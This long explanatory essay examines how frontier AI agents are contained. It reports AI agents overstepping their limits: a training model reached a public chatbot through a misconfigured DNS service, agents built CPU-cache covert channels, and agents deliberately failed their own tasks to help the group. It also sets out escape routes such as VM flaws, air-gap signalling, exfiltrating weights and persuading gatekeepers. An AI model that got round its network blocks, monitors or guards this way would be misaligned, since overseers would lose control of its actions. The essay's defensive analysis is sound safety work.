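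A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls the simulated computer but still has to escape it. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* mentions a flaw, disclosed in February, in open-source software that runs each sandbox inside a small virtual machine. The flaw let a user take full control within the virtual machine, but as far as anyone knows it did not endanger the computer underneath.

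The remaining escape route is a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines, or in hardware they share. Babcock and colleagues looked up the major sandboxing and virtualisation products for their 2017 paper and found that every one had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought developers could probably repair all the flaws a human could easily find, but saw no reason to expect the products to withstand a superhuman intelligence.

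Least-privilege credentials limit what an agent can do if it gets further than it should. Each password or access key permits only what one task needs and expires soon afterwards, so a stolen key gives limited access for a short time. This layer fails when somebody forgets a key, or gives a service broader rights than the agents that use it. An agent that controls such a service inherits its rights. A developer's care with its own keys also doesn't help when agents find other people's, as they did with the 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

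A network allowlist names the few destinations a machine may contact and blocks the rest. It makes most escape routes useless, including ones nobody has thought of, because the agent can't send anything to unlisted destinations. The remaining danger is that a permitted service may forward messages to a destination that is not permitted.

Diario TI reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The model tried to contact search engines directly, but the network blocked it. It then discovered that the environment's DNS service, which looks up the addresses of websites, was misconfigured and forwarded requests to the outside world. The model used this service to send questions to a public chatbot. The block on ordinary traffic had worked as intended, but nobody had thought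 of the DNS service as a way out. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and restricted DNS lookups to approved addresses.

Separating agents prevents them from pooling what they know. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some were willing to fail their own tasks to gather information for the group. Estimates based on what one agent can break may therefore be far too low for a thousand agents working together.

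Complete separation is hard to achieve on shared machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, OpenAI asked agents in separate virtual machines to exchange dummy secrets without a network connection or writable shared files. The agents succeeded by reading timing differences in their shared processor. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973, and researchers had already demonstrated one between rented cloud machines in 2017. In most of OpenAI's tests, the company either pointed the agents at the channel or gave them a method. Most of the channels are slow. The result shows that capable agents can use such a channel when told to, but provides little evidence of how often they would look for one.

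The outermost layer is rapid termination. If an alarm goes off and somebody stops the run within minutes, an agent that has found a hole has little time to use it. This layer cannot undo what the agent has already done, and it depends on both the alarm and the people who respond to it.

Under a rule OpenAI described in August and has applied since then, its safety, security and research teams are paged about any likely breach of a critical security boundary and must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On September 20, Clubic reports, a top-priority alert arrived less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer took it up three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for almost two and a half hours until somebody cancelled it by hand. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took OpenAI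 twelve days, but stopping the run took far longer than the rule allowed.

### Why extra layers may add little

Suppose a developer runs an agent behind three layers, and the agent gets through each of them once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer failing doesn't make another more likely to fail, all three fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of runs, or one in a million. Over 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 10%.

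If the layers also share a flaw that opens all of them at once in one run out of 10,000, that flaw alone would produce 10 expected escapes in 100,000 runs, a hundred times as many as the independent failures.

| Number of layers | Expected escapes in 100,000 runs, independent failures only | Expected escapes with the shared flaw added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| 2 | 10 | about 20 |
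| 3 | 0.1 | about 10 |
| 4 | 0.001 | about 10 |

If the layers fail independently, the third layer cuts the expected number of escapes by a factor of 100. With the shared flaw, it only halves that number, and a fourth layer barely reduces it further. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the flaw, because it raises each layer's failure rate only from 1% to about 1.01%.

The figures are invented, but shared flaws are common. One flaw OpenAI found while testing its own defences was in Brotli, a compression library that many other programs include. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) lists Node.js, which runs web applications, and Envoy, which directs traffic between services, among the affected software. A developer who ran an agent's tools in Node.js and filtered its traffic with Envoy could have two layers with the same flaw. Brotli's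 source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody knew then that the error was a security problem, and the corrected versions came out only in October.

Layers can also share a flaw because of the people who set them up. If one engineer configures three layers under the same false assumption, all three will be wrong. Anthropic and its testing partner both believed that the machines were offline, so neither had reason to check for the other's mistake.

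In 2017, Babcock and colleagues proposed building the layers from dissimilar mechanisms. OpenAI adopted a similar principle in August, when it redesigned its networks so that compromising a single program or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. Both measures make shared flaws less likely, but neither rules them out.

Showing by testing that escapes are very rare takes an enormous number of runs. If the true rate of escape is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a developer needs about that many runs without an escape to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million runs. If one escape occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. Even if every run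 had been clean, the review would have supported only a rate below about one in 47,000.

Even three million clean runs would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that runs are independent and have the same odds of escape, but an agent that finds a hole can use it again or leave a note for other agents. A count from one model also doesn't carry over to a more capable one. And the count is only accurate if the developer notices every escape; Anthropic's first search missed one. Without a mathematical proof about the software, the practical alternative to waiting for failures is to attack the layers deliberately.

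### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, describes what the company built after the July attack and strengthened after the September incident. Its most advanced models now train without access to the live internet, in an "offline world" of stored web pages that they can search and browse. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents keep their browsers and programming tools but may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still use it.

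The environment is not completely offline either, because staff have to run and monitor experiments remotely. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI has placed most of the layers described above around the agents: restricted sandboxes, small virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters, divided networks and systems that stop a run when they detect danger.

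OpenAI then attacked this arrangement with its own models, which security engineers call red-teaming. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues had suggested putting a human security researcher in the AI system's position to see what the researcher could do. OpenAI instead used teams of AI agents, including a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised in hacking. The agents worked on isolated copies of the company's infrastructure and had its code and configuration details. They tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents they should have been unable to contact. Diario TI, citing Interesting Engineering, reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. That is as much text as a million or more novels.

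Some tests began with the agent already out of its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host machine. This is sensible because a developer might need a million runs to see three layers fail in sequence. By assuming that the inner layers have failed, the developer can measure the outer one directly. However, such a test does not show whether one flaw would open the inner and outer layers together.

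The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. They escaped from virtual machines by combining several flaws, moved between internal systems, and set up hidden channels between agents. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying they also found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that had kept a limited connection to the outside. OpenAI had deliberately kept these few services, so this is perhaps the most discouraging result of the exercise.

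OpenAI's overall verdict was more favourable. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, it says that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is compatible with the earlier result, because OpenAI's claim doesn't cover routes that were difficult to exploit or that would have set off an alarm. The boundary therefore depends partly on the alarms and on how fast somebody responds to them, and in September the response was slow even though the alarm was prompt.

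The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This could mean that few were left, or that the models searching for them were not capable enough to find the rest. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today. The 2017 guidelines quote a maxim named after the security expert Bruce Schneier, that anyone can invent a security system that they themselves cannot break. A company that tests its defences with an attacker it also built is close to that situation. Red-team agents might also fail to report everything they find, which matters more if the exercise was prompted by doubt about whether such models behave as intended.

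### The terms on which training resumed

OpenAI restarted training on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, and published its account of the new defences three weeks later. It did not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot. Other frontier training continues without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company did not specify what those safeguards would look like.

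The company has also made large-scale red-teaming part of the evidence it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, explains the idea behind this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptable. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. The paper describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each generation of models develops new abilities, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

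Such a process would be stronger if someone outside the company decided whether the evidence was sufficient. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both bodies belong to the organisation whose training they could delay.

Almost everything known about the rebuilt environment comes from OpenAI, including the design of the layers, the scale of the red-teaming, the finding that there was no remaining route to the internet that was both easy and hidden, and the claim that the flaws have been repaired. Outsiders can confirm some of the flaws the agents found. Brotli and Node.js issued fixes, and Diario TI reports that the security firm Imperva reproduced an attack using the Brotli flaw a day after Node.js released its fix. This shows that the agents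 could find serious flaws, but not how well the environment resists the agents.

The closest thing to an independent check is a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that METR and Redwood Research carried out earlier in 2026. They reported on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. That flaw is more serious than most because OpenAI's case for the new boundary relies on monitoring to detect an attempt to leave. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs.

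### Guidance for other testers

Most organisations that test AI agents cannot use hundreds of billions of tokens to attack their own network. On November 12, 2026, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for a wider audience of organisations that test the hacking skills of AI models or want to use the models in cyber defence. It is particularly meant for cases where an agent can run code or reach a network, or where the testers have turned off a model's own safeguards.

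The guidance recommends that organisations work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should limit those permissions and issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. They should also test their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. They should fix weaknesses and apply what they learn from incidents to later tests.

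Much of this matches what OpenAI did. The advice on shutdown addresses its automatic stop, which failed in September. A realistic rehearsal might have exposed the fault before an agent did. The guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Anthropic's case illustrates the risk of relying on prompts, because its prompts were wrong about the internet connection.

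OpenAI's rule against live internet access is stricter than any of the key actions in the Australian guidance, which focus on limiting and supervising whatever access an agent has. The difference is reasonable, because a company training a new model does not yet know what the model will do and can build a substitute for the web. An organisation that wants to know whether an agent can help defend its network may have to let the agent use some of that network.

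The UK's AISI used to give its agents open internet access to make its tests realistic, but it has also moved towards tighter limits. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around October 1, after tightening its internet controls, starting to monitor tests as they run, and reconsidering how it designs them.

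The Australian guidance explicitly excludes production environments, where organisations regularly use agents. OpenAI also relies less on this kind of boundary once a model leaves the laboratory. During training, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is least certain how the model will behave. As employees and then customers start using the model, the model gains access to real files and websites, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the product.

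## What does physical isolation add, and what does it cost?

In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from sandboxes that had no direct connection to it. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan's explanation that OpenAI had switched the internet off with a software setting on shared cloud computers rather than by unplugging a cable. An agent that finds a flaw in the software may be able to undo a setting, but it can't plug a cable back in. Physical barriers therefore tend to fail for different reasons than the software layers inside them. A bug in a compression library might open two software filters at once, but the physical barrier would still be in place.

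*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what thorough isolation would involve. It is a draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined for protecting model weights. The draft mainly addresses states that try to steal weights and leaves measures specific to misbehaving AI systems to later versions, but many of its measures would also hinder such systems.

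### The measures one by one

An air gap is a form of escape prevention because it leaves an agent with no network route for sending out weights or attacking other people's machines. But the term "air gap" is imprecise. Thiergart and colleagues call their network air-gapped even though it may join several sites over long-distance encrypted links. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" that underplays the compromises needed for connected services.

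Isolated systems also need data from outside. Under the draft standard, all of it waits in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best screening available would not stop a sophisticated attacker. Where data only needs to flow one way, operators can use a data diode, which physically prevents it from flowing back.

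Operators can also limit an AI system's effects by putting an air gap around things it might damage. According to Computertrends, the American nuclear regulator requires power plants to separate reactor safety systems from outside communication with an air gap or a data diode. Vaughan wants similar separation for electricity grids, waterworks and air traffic control. He would also ban AI from these isolated networks, because an air gap can't protect them from a system installed on them.

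Building controls limit what people can carry. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Thiergart and colleagues want rooms without wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, without windows. People would enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. RAND adds routine equipment inspections. These measures prevent escape, mainly through thieves and dishonest employees, although the two-person rule should also make it harder for a system to win over a lone technician.

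Shielding guards against leaks through signals that equipment gives off unintentionally. An eavesdropper can sometimes recover data from a computer's radio emissions or from small changes in the power it draws. Metal in the walls blocks the radio signals, and separate power equipment hides the changes in power draw. Shielding is also a form of escape prevention, and it matters most once the easier routes are closed.

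A limit on the outbound data rate slows a connection without cutting it. The draft standard puts a physical limit at the edge of each "weight enclave", a sealed part of the network where machines have direct access to the weights. The limit is meant to keep the weights in even if other protections fail. It prevents escape by holding back the weights, and it also bounds effects by restricting how much other data can leak, as Lampson's cap on covert channels does.

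Special hardware could keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor that uses them. The processor would run only code that the developer had signed, and it would deny the rest of the computer access to its memory. An agent that took over the computer still couldn't read the weights, and a thief who copied the encrypted file couldn't run it. This would prevent the weights from escaping but would not limit what the model does with its tools. Current chips don't fully provide this protection. Some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, depend on the computer's main processor, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security claims. New hardware features take years to develop, so developers would have to ask for them long before they need them.

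The last measure is a power cut-off, a switch on the electricity supply that no software controls. It stops everything running in the building, which limits the effects of an escape but doesn't prevent one. Copies and programs elsewhere keep running. Such a switch would have been useful in September, when OpenAI's automatic stop failed. In *What went wrong*, Gold reports a related suggestion from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, that developers should be able to turn off a model's network access by hand.

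Moving the weights should require two people's approval, but one person should be able to cut the power, because waiting for a second person would delay the shutdown. The American government guidance that the draft builds on also tells organisations to consider the risk of delay where safety depends on an immediate response.

### Signals across an air gap

Computers without a network connection can still leak data. Mordechai Guri, an Israeli security researcher, has demonstrated many ways this can happen. Researchers group such covert channels into electromagnetic, acoustic, thermal and optical ones. *Mind The Gap* (2024) cites examples that use mobile phone frequencies, the noise of a hard drive and the lights on a router.

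These channels vary widely in speed. *xLED* (2017), by Guri and colleagues, lists rates from 0.25 bits a second for the noise of a cooling fan to 4,800 bits a second for radio emissions from a USB connection. Guri's *RAMBO* (2024) reports hundreds of bits a second from a computer's memory to a nearby receiver. Faster channels exist, and *SATAn* (2022) cites a paper that claims the fastest electromagnetic one. *SATAn* also cites a channel that uses magnetic fields to get data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, so radio shielding does not stop every signal.

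These experiments establish that an air gap does not stop all communication, but they provide much less evidence about how often a leak would succeed against a guarded building. The attacker needs malware on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby, and the researchers arranged both. Distance helps a good deal in some cases. *COVID-bit* (2022), for example, advises in its subtitle staying at least two metres from the author's air-gapped computer. *RAMBO* also cites malware that crosses air gaps on USB drives, which is probably the more practical route for most attackers.

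An AI system changes the problem because it could be the malicious program, and another copy of it could be the receiver. In *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, Dellinger (2026) reports a warning from Noam Brown of OpenAI that air-gapping might not stop models from communicating with one another. Dellinger concedes the point but thinks the industry should deal with more immediate threats first.

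Dellinger has the better argument about attacks on outsiders. A signal that travels from one rack to the next is still inside the building, and agents that want to reach another company need a connection to the outside. Brown's concern matters more where a developer relies on agents being unable to cooperate. Data centres pack machines closely together, and *xLED* describes a method that let two adjacent air-gapped computers exchange data in both directions. Short messages like those the agents exchanged in July don't need a fast channel.

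### Large weights and small messages

The time needed to move data is its size divided by the rate of the connection. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 8 trillion bits. A one-kilobyte message, roughly a thousand characters, takes up 8,000 bits.

| Outbound rate | Time for the weights | Time for the message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | about 13 minutes | under a millionth of a second |
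| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.008 seconds |
| 4,800 bits a second (fastest channel in the *xLED* list) | about 53 years | under 2 seconds |
| 1 kilobit a second | over 250 years | 8 seconds |
| 0.25 bits a second (slowest in the *xLED* list) | about a million years | about 9 hours |

Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its report on the model's safeguards lists "egress bandwidth controls", meaning limits on outbound traffic, and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, says the controls are meant to prevent theft of the entire weights. According to Anthropic's statement, preserved on the website AI for Less Suffering, they use the size of the weights "to create a security advantage". The company expected to reach limits so low that even an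 intruder who had compromised much else would struggle to remove the weights before somebody noticed.

So the right limit depends on how quickly the developer notices a leak. In the twelve days that OpenAI needed to notice in July, a connection of about 7.7 megabits a second could carry out all the weights in the example, and a connection of 1 megabit a second could carry out about 13% of them. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed from January to August, which would have been long enough to transfer all the weights even at 1 megabit a second.

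The limit also has to apply to all connections combined, because a thousand lines of 1 megabit per second each could move the weights in a little over two hours. A thief who can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, at some loss of quality, needs half the time.

None of this stops short messages. A kilobyte can hold a stolen password or instructions to an accomplice, and takes eight seconds to send at 1 kilobit a second. A developer could lower the limit until a kilobyte took days to send, but then the system could hardly answer a question. Some valuable secrets are also small. RAND observes that a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A follow-up RAND report finds that the techniques behind AI progress are far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people.

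### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and classified protection by which attackers it should stop. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, and the firm later built the tests involved in Anthropic's four incidents.

A system at SL1 can withstand amateurs, and one at SL3 should withstand cybercrime syndicates and dishonest insiders. SL2 falls between the two. SL4 is meant to protect against attacks by states. At this level, the developer stops trusting ordinary hardware and software at critical points and sets up four independent layers of security.

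SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states consider their top priority. Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's requirements for this level include:

- weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving users;
- more guards, supervised access for everyone, and hardware with most means of communication disabled;
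- hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers;
- mathematical verification of key hardware components;
- eight independent layers of security.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed about whether the higher levels made sense. Some believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted any system could seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. An essay for IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

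Developers do not publicly state their security level, as the task force's lead acknowledged in the talk *Security*, so it is hard to tell how far they have come. Anthropic has been fairly specific about whom it defends against. Its standard for Claude Opus 4 covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. This standard is close to SL3 and well short of SL5. The LessWrong post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, which quotes the standard, argues that Anthropic probably fails to meet it.

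OpenAI announced in August 2026 that work on its Astra models required its strictest security safeguards, but it used its own terms and didn't name a RAND level. Senior security staff at both companies contributed to the draft SL5 standard, which notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

Reaching SL5 would not by itself contain an AI system, because RAND's levels measure how well a developer protects weights from theft, not how well it controls a running model. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and most of their barriers would work against it. But under their plan, AI models doing research run their experiments outside the weight enclaves, in restricted software environments on the wider isolated network. An agent that broke out of such an environment couldn't reach Hugging Face, but it could still attack the developer's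 own network, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19.

### What isolation costs

The first drawback is slower research. The draft standard forbids researchers from writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave. They must test each program and get it signed before using it near the weights. Each enclave must also stay in a single building, and any transfer above the rate limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A developer that trains one model across several data centres might have to synchronise them once a day by courier, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible.

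Researchers would also have to change where they work. Ji told Gold that stricter testing might require flying engineers to a data centre to plug in on site. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objects that air-gapping would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, according to Lowyat.NET's report *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The draft standard partly addresses this objection by allowing remote offices, for example in San Francisco, if they meet the same physical requirements and connect over encrypted links. Researchers could then stay in the city but would work without phones in a guarded room. The draft leaves open whether such links can withstand attack by a leading state.

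An isolated network can't fetch software updates from the internet, so staff have to bring them in, screen them and install them. Known flaws stay unpatched until they do. At RAND's highest security level, engineers also may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. OpenAI's package service met the same need for outside software on a smaller scale. With an air gap, the company would have had to copy in every package beforehand.

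Limits on outgoing data are least suited to models that serve the public. If a million people are using a chatbot at once and each receives 200 characters a second, the service sends out 1.6 gigabits a second. Someone who could hide the model's weights in that traffic could get them out in 83 minutes. A limit of 1 megabit a second would stretch that to 93 days but leave enough capacity for only 625 users. A limit that hardly affects a training cluster would therefore ruin a public service. This may be part of the reason RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about rate limits, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

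RAND calls for new hardware that could serve a model without exposing its weights. Until such hardware exists, a developer that trains a model behind an air gap and then releases it online will also have a less protected copy of the weights outside it. Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they write mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research and would gain more from using their best models internally than from selling access.

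### The argument over air-gapped testing

After the Hugging Face attack, several security professionals called for complete isolation. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture: "You need true air gap so that these agents can’t jump." Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos made the same recommendation in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. In Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), the researcher Martin Boone blamed human error and said that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet.

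Adler doubts that the benefit would justify the burden, especially for a company that did this alone, though he told Gold that the industry should treat the July attack as a warning shot. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September that almost every post he wrote drew five to ten comments asking why the company didn't just disconnect its models. He replied that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. He still considered secure sandboxing a tractable problem.

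The two sides are partly talking about different things. Adler and the engineer have whole data centres and training programmes in mind, whereas Sidhu, Pilling and Boone were talking about tests of dangerous models. The case for an air gap is strong for hacking tests, because the targets can sit on the same isolated network as the agent and testers can load the necessary software in advance. An air gap would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It would not suit tests like AISI's, which included internet access by design.

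Physical isolation has much greater drawbacks for training, and OpenAI settled on its offline world, which is less isolated than an air gap. Even so, the move to stronger isolation was slow, and many Astra workloads had still not moved in August.

Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Gold that companies have a strong incentive to do without security controls unless their competitors have them too. In October, however, two leading developers tightened their restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that Anthropic began to limit its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

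## Can a system do harm without leaving?

Cutting an AI system's internet connection leaves at least one channel open, because somebody has to use what the system produces. A sealed computer that sends out nothing is safe but useless to its owner. Even a researcher who only studies the system's internal processing may act on what they learn.

One argument that escape prevention is not enough is that even a perfectly contained system can do harm through its output. A system is useful only if its output changes what people do. Output that can change this for the better can also change it for the worse, and the system has some influence over which happens. The risk would be small if people could always tell good output from bad before using it, but often they can't, because they consult the system about things they can't work out themselves.

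How much harm a system can do without escaping depends mostly on how hard its output is to check. Anyone with a computer can confirm the factors of a very large number by multiplying them, even if finding them took years, but there is no such test for a ten-year economic plan.

The harm can come about in three ways, and they call for different defences:

- **Release.** The system persuades a person to let it out. This is an escape, and the operators know in advance which people could cause it.
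- **Action on its behalf.** The system stays where it is and persuades a person to do something for it, as AISI's agents tried to do with a software maintainer in July. Anyone who reads the output is a possible target.
- **A hidden fault.** The system supplies code or a design that does something its users don't expect. It doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the users asked for the product. The fault also stays in place after the operators switch the system off. If the faulty program opens a connection back into the sandbox, a permitted output leads to an escape.

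### The AI-box experiments

The best-known evidence about whether people would release a contained AI comes from a role-playing game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work MIRI supports, was arguing with people who thought a sealed computer with one text channel would contain a superintelligent machine. They were sure that nothing it wrote could make them let it out. He offered to play the machine and pay them if they didn't let it out.

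The two players talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other the gatekeeper, who has sole power to release it. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse to release the AI with or without a reason, even by dropping out of character. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and it works within the game. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Afterwards the players reveal only the result, unless both agree to say more.

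Yudkowsky won in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and in July against David McFadzean, with $20 at stake. He wrote down the full rules only after these two games. He later played three more for larger sums, won one, lost two, and then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he began to lose. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, which they weren't, three wins in five games would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

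Other people's results are less favourable to the AI. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two games that Tuxedage played in 2013, after an earlier loss. He won one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic, under stricter rules that stopped the gatekeeper from doing other things during the game. He then lost both games of his next round. Tuxedage believed that gatekeepers should win by default, and at first he knew of only two AI players who had won, himself and Yudkowsky. Others have won since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later defeat.

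These games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". The secrecy rule is sensibly meant to stop readers from looking at a transcript and deciding that the same words would never have worked on them, but it also prevents them from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper might, for example, have let the AI win so that the public would take the danger more seriously, which a guard in charge of a real machine would have no reason to do. One reader did see the logs of Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, but other readers still don't know what the winning argument was.

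Role-play also distorts the incentives, though the direction is unclear. In the online discussion *AI box role plays*, one participant argues that a real guard should be harder to persuade because the consequences are real. Another replies that a player who wants to win will ignore the consequences, while a real guard might open the box if that seemed better than keeping it shut. A real AI could offer the guard a real cure, and could be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

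A single honest win by the AI in these games is enough to refute the claim that a determined person can always just say no. The games can't show how often a trained guard would fail, and they barely cover the other two kinds of harm. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a dangerous blueprint or gives it a partial internet connection. He suggested later variants in which the AI could win in such a way, or would have to persuade a committee, but left it to others to try them.

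### How persuasive current systems are

Much better measurements now exist, although they concern ordinary opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, funded by AISI, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

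The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters among them chose the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, still did better than every group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
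| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It narrowed the gap, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. When the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

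The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel lied to.

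This evidence applies only indirectly to guards. A guard knows he is talking to an AI and has orders to refuse, whereas the participants had no reason to resist. Moving someone's opinion by 13 points on a scale is also much easier than getting him to break a rule he is paid to keep. The coaching went to the persuaders, so the study does not show how much training would help their listeners resist.

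The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters for elections, but it is little help with a guard, who has to give in only once. SoundLogic later said that, after some thought, he no longer agreed with his decision to let Tuxedage out, but by then a real AI would already have left the box.

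The study is more directly relevant to whether a system can get people to act for it. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups. The donations were real but small, and the effect on a new donation had disappeared about four and a half months later.

A boxed system might also learn a great deal about the few people who talk to it every day, though it is unclear how much this would help it persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One group found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Tuxedage advises against playing the AI-box game with friends, partly because an AI player who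 knows the gatekeeper can tailor the arguments.

### Restricting the system to answers

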